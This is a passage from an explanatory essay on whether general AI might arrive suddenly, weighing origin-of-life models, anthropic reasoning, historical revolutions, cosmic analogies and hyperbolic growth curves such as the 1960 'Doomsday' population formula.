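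This account comes closest to the single-event claim. Each molecule in the ring multiplies faster when its helpers are more common, so the ring's growth rate rises with its size, which makes its growth hyperbolic. A new ring that is ten times as efficient as the old one but only 1% as common would multiply at 10 × 0.01, or one-tenth, of the old ring's rate, so it would lose despite its better design. The first ring to become common would therefore keep its place more or less permanently.

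The biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out that a molecule that benefits from the ring without helping the other molecules copy themselves can multiply at the ring's expense until the ring collapses. Later modellers found that rings can survive if the molecules are spread over a surface or held in small compartments, because groups with too many of these unhelpful molecules die out. This makes hypercycles more believable. But compartments that grow and divide compete much as ordinary cells do, so hypercycles lose much of their winner-takes-all character, and a better newcomer can win from a small start.

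### Networks in which nothing copies itself

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman suggested that life may have begun without any self-copying molecule. He proposed that it may have started as an autocatalytic set, a self-sustaining network of molecules in which each member forms from available raw materials with the help of another member. For example, if A speeds up the making of B, B speeds up the making of C, and C speeds up the making of A, the set as a whole makes more of itself.

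Kauffman argued in 1986 that such a network becomes almost inevitable once a soup contains enough kinds of molecule. Suppose, for illustration, that each molecule has a one-in-a-million chance of speeding up any given reaction, and that there are ten reactions for each kind of molecule. A soup with 1,000 kinds has 10,000 reactions, and each molecule speeds up 0.01 of them on average, so the links between molecules are too scattered to join up. A soup with 100,000 kinds has a million reactions, and each molecule speeds up one on average. Around that point the links begin to join into closed loops, and a large network forms quite suddenly, even though the variety of molecules has built up gradually.

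His assumption that any molecule is equally likely to catalyze any reaction favors the theory, since real catalysts speed up only certain reactions and real chemical mixtures have many side reactions that use up material. Vera Vasas, Eörs Szathmáry and Mauro Santos raised a more serious objection in 2010. In their simulations, such networks hardly evolved, because a network that changed its composition tended to drift back. If they are right, a self-sustaining network could appear abruptly and then evolve very little until something with better inheritance arose.

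### Phase transitions and the case for continuity

A phase transition is an abrupt change of state under gradually changing conditions, such as water freezing as it cools. In 2008, Martin Nowak and Hisashi Ohtsuki built a model of life's origin that has one. In the model, random chains made from two kinds of letter grow one letter at a time. Some chains become more common because they form more easily, which is selection without copying. When some chains can also copy themselves, they remain a minority until the copying rate passes a critical value, then crowd out the rest. In 2017, Cole Mathis, Tanmoy Bhattacharya and Sara Walker found a similarly abrupt transition in a model where replicators draw on a limited stock of recycled material.

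The models show that a slow change in chemistry could have had a sudden result, but not that it did, because the modellers built the ability to copy into them. As with Fermi's reactor, an observer who knew the critical rate could also have predicted the change.

Iris Fry, a philosopher and historian of biology, made the best-known philosophical case for continuity in a 1995 paper, *Are the Different Hypotheses on the Emergence of Life as Different as They Seem?* Her "continuity thesis" holds that no unbridgeable gap separates living from lifeless matter, and that physical processes make life likely under suitable conditions. She contrasted this with the view that life began through an almost miraculous accident. She argued that researchers who disagree about RNA and networks all share the thesis, and must do so, because an almost miraculous accident would leave them no process to investigate.

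Fry gives scientists a good reason to work as if the continuity thesis were true. This is weaker than a reason to believe it, because life could still have begun with a rare accident, even if that would be frustrating to study. The thesis also allows for thresholds. Freezing, for example, is abrupt, but physics explains it without a gap. The thesis does rule out a molecule that appears once, against astronomical odds, and starts life. People who compare the origin of life with AGI usually have that version in mind.

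### A soup of random programs

People can rerun a simulation thousands of times, which they can't do with the early Earth. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer with 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes of random code, and let them overwrite one another without setting a goal or rewarding any behavior. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, such as moving a pointer or copying a byte. In every round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and split the result in two again. Instructions and data shared the same space, so a program could rewrite itself and its partner.

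To detect a change, the researchers measured how much further the soup could be compressed than its mix of bytes would explain. Random code allows almost no extra compression, while a soup full of copies allows a lot. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. A few runs changed almost immediately, and others took thousands of epochs. In one run traced in detail, the first replicator formed at about epoch 2,355. It could not tolerate the zeros that then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators eventually took over.

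The team concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote one another. Lucky starting code could explain few of the takeovers, since only 3 of 1,000 runs had changed state by epoch 128. Random mutation was not essential, because about half the runs changed state without it.

Replicators took a long time to appear but spread quickly once they did. Where any program can meet any other, a replicator that doubles every epoch needs only 17 doublings to fill the soup. When the researchers arranged the programs on a grid and let them meet only near neighbours, replicators spread as a wave, and the time they needed grew with the width of the grid. The choice of programming language mattered even more. In a version of the language Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, almost every run changed state within 1,000 epochs. In a language called SUBLEQ, no run did, even after billions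 of executions. The shortest replicator the team could write for it by hand took 60 bytes, and a modified version still needed 25. Nobody knows whether the chemistry of the early Earth was more like Forth or more like SUBLEQ.

Self-copying programs had appeared in random code before. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) cites John Koza, who found some by random search. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) relates the soup to Nils Barricelli's much earlier experiments, in which self-copying patterns emerged from simple rules.

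The most useful criticism came from the same group at Google. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that tests whether a single program can copy itself, so they no longer had to wait for replicators to take over the soup. The soup produced its first replicator after an average of 5 million programs. Drawing completely random programs took 29 million, but drawing random programs in which about half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000, and a further small adjustment reduced this to 94,000. The programs' interactions were therefore not an especially powerful way to find replicators, although a replicator does need interactions to spread.

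Five million programs amount to fewer than 40 epochs in a soup of the original size. Knierim and colleagues used a slightly different version of the language, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap between 40 epochs and several thousand suggests that replicators had probably been forming and dying out long before one took over. When the original researchers planted a working replicator in a fresh soup, it took over within 128 epochs only 22% of the time, which is consistent with this explanation. A replicator that lands second in its pair can be overwritten before it can act. The sudden event on the charts was the takeover, and the better detector would have found replicators earlier.

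### How early life appeared

All known cells descend from a population that biologists call the last universal common ancestor, or LUCA. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) estimates that LUCA lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range from 4.09 to 4.33 billion. The researchers compared genes across living species, using the number of differences as a rough clock and fossils to set the clock's speed. They chose genes that had duplicated before LUCA. Every later split between species shows up in both copies, so each fossil date could constrain the clock twice.

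They estimate that LUCA was already complex, with about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria, and an early immune system, which suggests that viruses were already attacking it. It probably lived among other microbes that have left no known descendants. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, dates the first oceans to about 4.4 billion years ago. On these figures, chemistry and evolution took roughly 200 million years to produce something like a modern bacterium from lifeless water.

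The date may be wrong. Becerra and Goldman (2024), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Early Evolution*, describe LUCA's genome and way of life as contentious. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, warns that non-biological processes can affect the chemical traces researchers use to date early microbes. According to Endres, the oldest undisputed fossils are just under 3.5 billion years old.

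Even if the date is right, life could have begun early without beginning suddenly. Two hundred million years is short compared with Earth's age, but it is most of the time since the first dinosaurs, and leaves plenty of room for a gradual build-up. A single common ancestor also doesn't imply a single origin. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites an older estimate that life could have started at least ten times, with one line surviving. Alternatively, the first life to become common may have eaten or outcompeted any that arose later. In either case, all life today would share one ancestor.

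### Learning from a case that observers were bound to see

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter showed why it is risky to infer from life's early start that life begins easily, as many people do. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. Carter saw no reason why evolution should take roughly as long as a star lasts. If evolution typically needed far less time, observers should find themselves on a much younger planet. If it typically needs far more, most planets never produce observers, and those that do tend to produce them late. Carter preferred the second explanation and concluded that human evolution included at least one "hard step", meaning a step that would usually take longer than the time available.

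On the rare planets where all the hard steps happen in time, they tend to be spread fairly evenly over the available period, however hard each one is. Suppose this period lasts 5.3 billion years from the first oceans, and life began within the first 0.2 billion. If the origin of life was the only hard step, the chance of so early a start is about 4%. If it was the first of five, the chance is about 18%, because the other four must happen in the time that remains. An early start is therefore weaker evidence against a very unlikely origin than it seems. Carter at first expected only one or two hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he revised the number and asked whether the origin of life was one of them.

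Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, offer a simple way to weigh the evidence. They compare the view that life starts readily on planets like Earth with the view that it hardly ever does. If life starts readily, an early start is almost certain. If it hardly ever starts, the only planets that matter are those where it started soon enough for observers to exist by now, and on those it could have started at any point in the permitted time with equal probability. The evidence therefore favours the first view by a factor of about

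$$R\approx\frac{\text{time within which life had to start}}{\text{time within which it did start}}$$

Suppose that observers need at least 3 billion years to evolve. Oceans existed from 4.4 billion years ago, so life had to start within 1.4 billion years of that. By Moody and colleagues' date, it started within 0.2 billion years, so R is 1.4/0.2, or 7. Someone who began with even odds that life starts readily should now be 7/8, or about 88%, confident. Someone who began at 1% should move from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 7 to 99, or about 7%. If observers need 4 billion years instead, life had only 0.4 billion years to start, R falls to 2, and the person who began at 1% should move to about 2%.

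Earth can't be treated as a planet picked at random, because observers can only find themselves on a planet with life. People usually make the mistake of ignoring this. If life starts on one planet in a million, a random planet has less than a one-in-a-million chance of early life, so Earth's early life then looks like overwhelming evidence against rare life. In Spiegel and Turner's own scenarios, R ranged from 1.1 to 15, apart from a purely hypothetical one in which life began within ten million years. They concluded that the answer depended mostly on what a person believed beforehand.

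Kipping thinks the evidence has since become strong. Allowing for uncertainty about how long intelligence takes to evolve, he derives minimum odds that, on current dates, equal the life span of Earth's biosphere divided by twice the time life took to appear. With 5.3 billion years and 0.2 billion years, that gives 13 to 1, just above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. He notes that the result depends on the new date for LUCA, and that conditions like Earth's may be rare. The conclusion also depends on the starting belief, since the sceptic who began at 1% would move only to about 12%. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, showed that seemingly rival formulas differ only in which facts are assumed to be known already. They agree with Spiegel and Turner that the early start does not rule out a very rare origin.

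These calculations cannot test whether life began suddenly, because they assume that it did. Spiegel and Turner treat life's origin as one instantaneous event to keep the mathematics simple, and say that a complex chain of events over a long period is far more plausible. In Kipping's paper, a "rapid" origin means a short wait before life appears, so his 13 to 1 result is not evidence that life began in a single dramatic step.

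Mills and colleagues question whether hard steps exist. They grant that the popular candidates (the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans) fit Carter's model quite well, with an average gap of about 0.84 billion years between them. But complex cells, animals and humans all need oxygen, and the early atmosphere had virtually none, so they may have come late because the planet was not ready. Each may have been likely once conditions allowed it, and may look unique only because rivals died out or never established themselves. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have disproved hard steps. Whichever explanation is right, their history of oxygen is directly relevant to how quickly life's effects followed.

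### A sharp beginning with slow effects

Even if life began suddenly with one molecule, its major effects on the planet took billions of years to appear. Oxygen first persisted in the atmosphere above trace amounts between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, when up to 52% of Earth's history had passed. That was nearly two billion years after LUCA, by Moody and colleagues' date. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through Earth's history. Mills and colleagues estimate that before then, people could not reliably have breathed the air or lit a fire in it. Nearly all life was microscopic until roughly 600 million years ago.

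Moody and colleagues think that gases released by the earliest microbes may already have been changing the atmosphere in LUCA's time. But they estimate that life then produced about a thousandth as much organic matter each year as it does today.

Oxygen took a long time to build up in the atmosphere because other things had to happen first, not because early life copied itself slowly. With unlimited food, a replicator that doubled once a year would go from one copy to 10³⁰ in a century, which is roughly the number of microbes alive now. But photosynthesis that releases oxygen had to evolve. After that, according to Mills and colleagues, the atmosphere may have changed within about 100,000 years, or it may have taken hundreds of millions of years while volcanoes and rocks kept absorbing the oxygen.

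People who debate whether the first replicator appeared suddenly often overlook that a sudden appearance would be a precedent only for an abrupt change of mechanism, not for a world transformed within months or years. To show that AI would act faster than microbes did, someone would have to identify the inventions and physical work still needed before a general AI could have large effects, and estimate how long each would take.

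## Comparing AI with revolutions and cosmic events

Nobody knows whether life began in a single event, and if it did, it changed the planet slowly. People who expect AGI to arrive suddenly usually also have in mind precedents such as the spread of farming, the Industrial Revolution, the Cambrian explosion of animal life and the Big Bang. These are all arguments from analogy, and philosophers have thought a lot about when such arguments work.

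### What makes an analogy strong

An argument from analogy lists ways in which two cases are alike and infers that they are alike in some further way. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the Sun and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they had living creatures too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses this as an example of very weak support. Reid had no reason to think that any of these features made a planet likely to have life.

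More resemblances would not necessarily have strengthened his analogy. For example, microbes live in Antarctica's frozen lakes, so perhaps simple life exists on Mars. Antarctica is more like the cold Mars of today than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, but life was more likely on ancient Mars because cold makes life harder.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions for arguing from analogy. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally linked in the known case to the feature being inferred, and the new case must not lack anything essential to that link. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid. By Hesse's standard, this analogy became unacceptable once they found that the total amount of heat, unlike the amount of a fluid, can change.

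Her conditions also exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour and crooked path. He predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attracted electricity. He was right, though he knew of no cause connecting this property to the other twelve. Paul Bartha's account, published in 2010, therefore requires only a clear connection of some kind in the known case and no critical difference in the new one. The connection determines which differences are critical. If the first replicator won because nothing could imitate it, AI developers' ability to imitate one another is a critical difference, but the absence of RNA in computers is not.

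Several analogies support a conclusion more strongly than one does, but only if they are independent. Farming fed the cities where science developed, and science helped industry develop, so these three revolutions are weaker evidence than three unconnected cases would be.

The philosopher John Norton doubts that there are any general rules for distinguishing good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each analogy depends on facts that people have to investigate case by case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gives little guidance when those facts are unclear, as they are for AGI. It also points out that many analogies are only meant to show that an idea deserves investigation. The idea of a sudden AGI easily meets that standard, but that doesn't make it probable.

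### The reference class problem

To estimate the probability that artificial general intelligence will arrive suddenly, people usually collect past cases and count how many were sudden. The set they choose is called the reference class. Every new case belongs to many classes, which can give very different answers. A 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs with 60-year-olds, with smokers and with marathon runners, and these groups have different death rates. Narrowing the class to 60-year-old smokers who run marathons makes it more relevant, but may leave too few people for a reliable estimate.

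The debate about AI involves the same trade-off. Hanson grouped AI with farming and industry, in a small class of economic speed-ups. Yudkowsky would compare it only with the origin of life, and one case can't provide a useful frequency. The physicist Eric Chaisson uses the broadest class. As Eden describes his theory, the rate at which energy flows through each unit of mass tracks the development of galaxies, living things and aeroplanes alike. On that cosmic scale, Chaisson sees no reason to treat superintelligence as more important than earlier steps.

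There is no neutral way to choose among these classes. A sensible forecaster tries several and reports how much the answers differ. If one class gives 5% and another 60%, past cases don't settle the question, and the forecaster needs to look at what would cause a jump.

### How long the revolutions took

The origin of farming has one of the best records. Archaeologists used to favour a model in which people domesticated crops quickly and deliberately in one core area. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift towards a model of slow, unplanned domestication along many parallel lines, although scholars still disagree. Wild cereals scatter their seeds when ripe, while domesticated ones hold on to them until people thresh them. *Long and attenuated* (Fuller, 2017) reports that this change and the increase in grain size took 2,000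 to 4,000 years. According to *Human-Plant Coevolution*, early finds of plant remains suggested a rapid transition, but later finds pointed to a long period in which people grew plants that were still wild.

Farming then spread slowly, at roughly one kilometre a year, or about 32 kilometres in a generation. Fort (2025), in *Tendencies in the Tempo of Prehistoric Agricultural Expansions*, reviewed twelve large expansions on four continents, with estimated rates from 0.5 to 3.6 kilometres a year. Farming took more than 3,000 years to reach northwestern Europe from the Middle East, according to the archaeologist Ron Pinhasi, quoted in Science News' *Waves of Grain*. Farmers who travelled by sea moved faster, covering 3,200 kilometres of the western Mediterranean in about 400 years.

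Farming also started slowly. Researchers simulated its spread from Jericho, starting with the earliest farming there nearly 12,000 years ago, but the simulated farming reached Europe about 2,000 years too early. The simulation worked better when it started around 9,000 years ago, after people in the Near East had combined innovations from different places into one set of crops and animals. People elsewhere also developed farming independently (Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues, 2025, *Unravelling domestication*). Farming is therefore a poor precedent for a sudden jump in one place.

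Archaeologists use the term "behavioural modernity" for habits such as making art, trading over long distances and hunting particular animals with specialised methods. *Expanding the causal menu* describes the old orthodoxy that these habits appeared together in Europe about 50,000 years ago. The archaeologist Richard Klein also favours a sudden change, but places it in Africa and attributes it to a genetic mutation affecting the brain. McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, challenged the idea that the change was sudden. They found evidence of many of these habits in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in place and time. They blamed the impression of a revolution on a Eurocentric bias, and traced the first signs of modern behaviour back 250,000 to 300,000 years.

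Their gradual account has needed revision too. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, agree that there was no single threshold, but they don't find steady accumulation either. Innovations appeared at different times in different parts of Africa and lasted for different periods, with long stretches of little change in between. They think population size and contact between populations mattered more than any simple change in the brain.

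The historian Steven Shapin begins *The Scientific Revolution* by denying that a scientific revolution took place. He describes varied practices and ideas that developed over nearly two centuries, without the abruptness that the word "revolution" implies. Yee (1997) notes in a review of the book that the label probably dates only from 1939.

Estimates of Britain's Industrial Revolution have changed even more. In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow dated the country's "take-off" to the two decades from 1783 to 1802. An influential index of industrial output had given cotton and iron 12% of the total each, twice their proper share, which inflated its growth rate. For example, if cotton and iron grow by 6% a year and everything else by 1%, total growth is 1.6% when the two together make up 12% of industry, but 2.2% when a statistician counts them as 24%.

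The economic historian Knick Harley corrected such errors in 1982. He estimated that national income per person grew by only 0.33% a year from 1770 to 1815, a rate at which it would take about 210 years to double, and by 0.86% a year from 1815 to 1841. Another historian, Nick Crafts, reached similar conclusions, and Crafts (2019) found that productivity had also grown much more slowly than was thought forty years earlier.

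The Cambrian explosion, in which most major groups of animals first appear as fossils, began about 539 million years ago. In the 1990s, better dating of volcanic rocks shortened the estimated length of the main burst to between 5 and 10 million years. Estimates for the whole episode now usually run from 13 to 25 million years. Large soft-bodied organisms, at least some of them animals, had already existed for more than 30 million years. Shells and skeletons fossilise much more easily than soft tissue, so some of the apparent explosion may reflect better preservation rather than the arrival of new groups.

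The last column of the table shows each change's length divided by the length of the era before it. The choice of era is partly subjective.

| Change | Older picture | Length on later estimates | Era before | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian explosion | 5–10 million years for the main burst | 13–25 million years | 3 billion years of life | under 1% |
| Behavioural modernity | About 10,000 years | About 250,000 years | 3 million years of stone tools | 8% |
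| Farming in the Near East and Europe | Quick domestication in one area | About 8,000 years, including its spread | 290,000 years of human foraging | 3% |
| Scientific Revolution | A single upheaval | Nearly 200 years | 1,900 years from Aristotle to Copernicus | 10% |
| Industrial Revolution | A take-off of about 20 years | About a century | 10,000 years of farming | 1% |

### Why slow changes look like events

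A slow change looks sudden from a great distance in time. On a timeline one metre wide that covers our species' 300,000 years, the 8,000 years over which farming began and spread take up less than three centimetres. A century of industrialisation takes up a third of a millimetre, about the thickness of a pencil line. On a timeline from 1700 to 1900, the same century would fill half the width.

Gaps in the evidence have a similar effect. Suppose people made one important innovation every 5,000 years between 95,000 and 50,000 years ago, ten in all. If archaeologists had found good sites from only 100,000 and 45,000 years ago, all ten would seem to arrive together. Imprecise dates make this worse, because a change that took 100 years and one that took 800 look the same when finds can be dated only to the nearest thousand years.

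These changes would have seemed slower to the people living through them. A farmer in inland Europe might have seen the frontier of farming move a day or two's walk in a lifetime. AI researchers are just as close to the change they study, so it may look gradual to them even if later historians see it as abrupt.

### Fast compared with what came before

A change can be slow by the standards of a human life and still break sharply with the past. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* describes such a change in early humans. For most of prehistory, a new kind of tool was followed by hundreds of thousands of years, sometimes over a million, in which little changed. About 100,000 years ago, innovations began to build on one another. Modern humans spread out of Africa around 70,000 years ago, and by 40,000 years ago they had driven every rival human species to extinction. These changes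 took about 60,000 years, a short time compared with the long periods of near-stasis before them.

The Industrial Revolution also looks more dramatic when compared with the growth that preceded it. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) found that trend growth in output per person was zero before the 1660s, then accelerated twice, once before the Industrial Revolution and once after it. Even Harley's modest growth rates were a real change from zero. But the first acceleration came about a century before the factories, so someone with good statistics would have seen a sign that the old pattern was ending.

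The answer shows that rates of change can rise a great deal and stay high. It supports fast acceleration and changes of mechanism, and it is a serious objection to expecting AI to follow the slow growth of the past few centuries. It gives much weaker support to a short transition in calendar time. That conclusion requires assuming that AGI's arrival will take about the same share of the preceding era as the earlier changes did.

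The table's shares run from roughly 1% to 10%. AI research has existed for about 70 years, so the same shares would give a transition of between eight months and seven years. One could equally start from the Industrial Revolution, about 250 years ago, and get two and a half to 25 years, or from the 2012 deep learning breakthrough and get seven weeks to 17 months. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of starting date, which is another form of the reference class problem. Nobody has offered a reason why the shares should apply to AI.

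### The Big Bang and black holes

Comparisons with the Big Bang and black holes depend mainly on the word "singularity". In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a singularity is where the equations give infinite values for quantities such as density. Most physicists think the theory stops applying there, and hope that a quantum theory of gravity will give finite answers. Tracing the universe's expansion backwards leads to a singularity about 13.8 billion years ago. The infinity marks a gap in the theory and does not measure how suddenly anything happened. No one knows of an era before the Big Bang, so it can't be an example of a break with an earlier trend.

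An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from inside which nothing can escape, including light. For a black hole of mass M that does not rotate, it lies at a distance of

$$r=\frac{2GM}{c^{2}}$$

from the centre, where G is the strength of gravity and c is the speed of light. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, that is about three kilometres. The formula contains no rate of change.

Eden explains why writers on AI use the image of an event horizon. Outsiders cannot see past the horizon, just as people cannot foresee what would follow superintelligence, and the horizon is also a point of no return. Unpredictability and irreversibility may be fair worries about AI, but either could apply to a change that took fifty years.

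Taken literally, the black hole analogy counts against a sudden arrival. Somebody falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon, while a distant observer would see them slow down and fade without ever crossing it. A horizon is also absolute, whereas our ability to predict technology declines gradually, from fairly good for next year to poor for the next few decades. By Bartha's standard, these comparisons fail at the start, because nothing in the physics connects a singularity or a horizon with the speed of technological change.

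### Humans and chimpanzees

Evolution is a much better comparison, since natural selection is the only process known to have produced general intelligence from scratch. Natural selection and AI training both try many variants and keep what works, without anyone specifying the finished design. In both, larger networks tend to be more capable, but size alone doesn't determine capability, since an elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's.

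The differences between AI development and evolution are just as important. Natural selection only rewards reproduction in present conditions, while AI developers choose what to reward and can change their minds. AI systems can also be copied exactly, send signals faster than brains do, and are not limited in size by a skull. Abilities also appeared in a different order, with language coming late in human evolution but early in AI.

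Many of these differences are reasons to expect AI to improve faster than brains did. They are weaker reasons to expect a jump above AI's own trend, because AI has always had fast signals and exact copying, so its past progress already includes their benefits.

The argument for a jump comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. Their lineages split perhaps six or seven million years ago, and the time since then is only about 1% of the time since animals first appeared. The two species still share most of their DNA, and a human brain has only about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. Yet humans have built cities and gone to the Moon, and chimpanzees now depend largely on humans for their survival. A small final improvement seems to have had an enormous effect, so one more improvement to AI might do the same. Yudkowsky compares general intelligence to a machine that becomes far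 more powerful once the last gear is in place, though he says the evidence only "lightly suggests" such a threshold.

One weakness of this comparison is that the species in between are extinct. Early human relatives had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres, *Homo erectus* typically had 900 or so, and modern humans have about 1,350. If all of these species were still alive, the gap would look more like a series of steps. Ability may not have risen as smoothly as brain size, but we can't establish that it jumped by comparing only the two ends of the series.

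Paul Christiano, who proposed the test based on world output, has a stronger reply. He argues that evolution selected for reproduction rather than the ability to build a civilisation, and for most of its history greater intelligence rarely helped a species reproduce. Once conditions favoured the abilities that make humans powerful, those abilities improved quickly. AI developers have been trying to make useful systems all along, so they are less likely to have missed a large, easy improvement. This reply assumes that developers know where to look. They could still miss a crucial ability if no product or benchmark rewards it until it is nearly complete.

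Another explanation is culture. Humans can go to the Moon because they inherit a vast amount of knowledge from earlier people, not because they are individually brilliant. Chimpanzees have traditions and sometimes teach, but *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence that they have accumulated improvements beyond tools with three parts.

A simple model shows how this could produce a large gap from a small difference. If each generation invents ten skills and passes on a fraction p of everything it knows, its stock of skills settles at

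$$N=\frac{10}{1-p}$$

If half of all skills survive each generation, the stock of skills settles at 20. At 90% it settles at 100, and at 99% it settles at 1,000. A slight improvement in each learner's reliability, from 90% to 99%, therefore makes the stock ten times as large. But at 99%, the stock takes about 100 generations, or 3,000 years, to get most of the way to 1,000.

Unlike early humans, language models start with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge, so if culture explains the gap, they can't repeat the human leap by acquiring that knowledge. But today's systems are still poor at retaining what they learn on the job and passing it on. Better long-term memory could take AI across a similar threshold, possibly in far less than 3,000 years, because computers share information much faster than people do. This is the most useful part of the comparison because researchers can measure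 how much AI systems retain and share.

The history of our species also gives little support for quick effects. People with roughly modern bodies existed for well over 200,000 years before anyone farmed, so whatever separated human minds from chimpanzee minds took a very long time to transform the world.

### Errors to look for

People tend to remember dramatic changes, so a list of remembered cases will make sudden change look more common than it is. If five of a hundred important changes were sudden, the rate is 5%, but a list of only those five would suggest that AGI will be sudden too. One sign of this mistake is that nobody can state the rule for including a case without using words such as "revolution" or "explosion". A better rule would include every technology that reached a certain share of the economy, whether or not anyone remembers its arrival.

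People can also easily pick the reference class after deciding on the conclusion. Someone who expects a jump thinks of nuclear chain reactions and the first replicator, while someone who expects gradual change thinks of electricity and railways, and each finds the other's examples irrelevant. One check is to ask whether they would have dropped an example if it had turned out the other way. Another is to try a slightly different class that is equally reasonable. If the answer changes completely, it came from the choice of class.

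Hindsight makes past changes look sharper and more predictable than they were. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial steam engines went into service, and mentioned steam engines only in passing. The phrase "industrial revolution" became common in English only in the 1880s, after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures on it appeared in print. Smith's lack of attention to steam engines doesn't prove that the change was sudden, since a slow start is easy to overlook. We can correct for hindsight by reading forecasts made before the event, including the many confident ones that proved wrong.

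## Extrapolating growth curves to a date

Some forecasters avoid choosing among precedents by fitting a single curve to thousands or even billions of years of growth and calculating when it would reach infinity. Versions of this method have given 1981, 2004, 2027, 2029 and 2047, and its most famous date, 13 November 2026, passed last month.

### Why some curves reach infinity

A quantity that grows exponentially keeps the same growth rate however large it becomes. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with size:

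$$\frac{dN}{dt}=aN^{1+k}$$

Here N is the size, t is time, and a and k are constants. Dividing by N shows that the growth rate is aNᵏ, so k = 0 gives ordinary exponential growth. If k is above zero, integrating from a starting size N₀ gives

$$N(t)=\left(N_0^{-k}-akt\right)^{-1/k}$$

The bracket shrinks steadily, and N becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at

$$t^{*}=\frac{1}{k\,aN_0^{k}}=\frac{1}{k\times\text{starting growth rate}}$$

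Any k above zero gives such a date, because the doublings keep getting shorter. With k = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next take 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. With a smaller k, the doublings shorten more slowly, but their total length is still finite.

The size of k matters as much as its sign. For an economy that now grows by 3% a year, the formula reaches infinity in 33 years if k = 1, in 333 years if k = 0.1, and in more than 3,000 years if k = 0.01. A positive k therefore means that the formula has an end date, but that date may be too distant to matter to anyone alive today.

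### Doomsday on a Friday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied this mathematics to the number of people on Earth. The three worked in an electrical engineering department. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. The engineers suggested that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted

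$$N=\frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}$$

where t is the year. In the notation above, k is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The typical error was only 7%. The year 2026.87 falls on 13 November 2026, which was a Friday, so the authors were probably joking about the exact day, but they gave the date a margin of just 5.5 years either way.

They also pointed out that Charlemagne could have used the same formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This shows only that older data lead to roughly the same date. It isn't a track record, because the date had not yet arrived.

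The formula gives a population of 2.8 billion for 1960, when there were 3.0 billion people. It stayed close for decades, reaching six billion in 1996, while the real population reached it in 1999. But it gives about 27 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion people, and 179 billion for November 2025.

The error would have been visible much sooner in the growth rate than in the population total. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which is 1.7% for 1968 and 3.6% for 1999. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) notes that the real rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell by half. In 1999 the formula's population estimate was only about 11% too high, but its growth rate was far above any the world had reached since 1960. The growth rate is the better first check on a forecast of this kind because the total includes centuries of earlier growth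 and is slow to show a change.

### What broke, and whether AI could repair it

Population growth had sped up because of a feedback loop. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food kept more people alive. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so nearly every improvement in farming increased the population. Then, in one country after another, births stopped rising with wealth and began to fall. Modis (2012) argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that rising living standards gave people things they would rather do than have children. He doubts that deliberate policy was the main cause, since only China, with about a fifth of the world's people, had imposed birth control nationwide.

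*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this break to explain two facts that seem to conflict. Growth has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, yet output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Extra output used to lead to more workers, capital and technology, which together raised output further and made growth accelerate. That acceleration ended once extra output stopped leading to more people.

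AI could restore the feedback loop between research and output. Money can't quickly buy more human researchers, but it could buy more chips, and if AI can do research, more chips mean more researchers. Their ideas would raise output, which would pay for more chips. A reader's review of the essay *1960 the Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* points out that AI systems can copy themselves, so human population growth would no longer be the main constraint.

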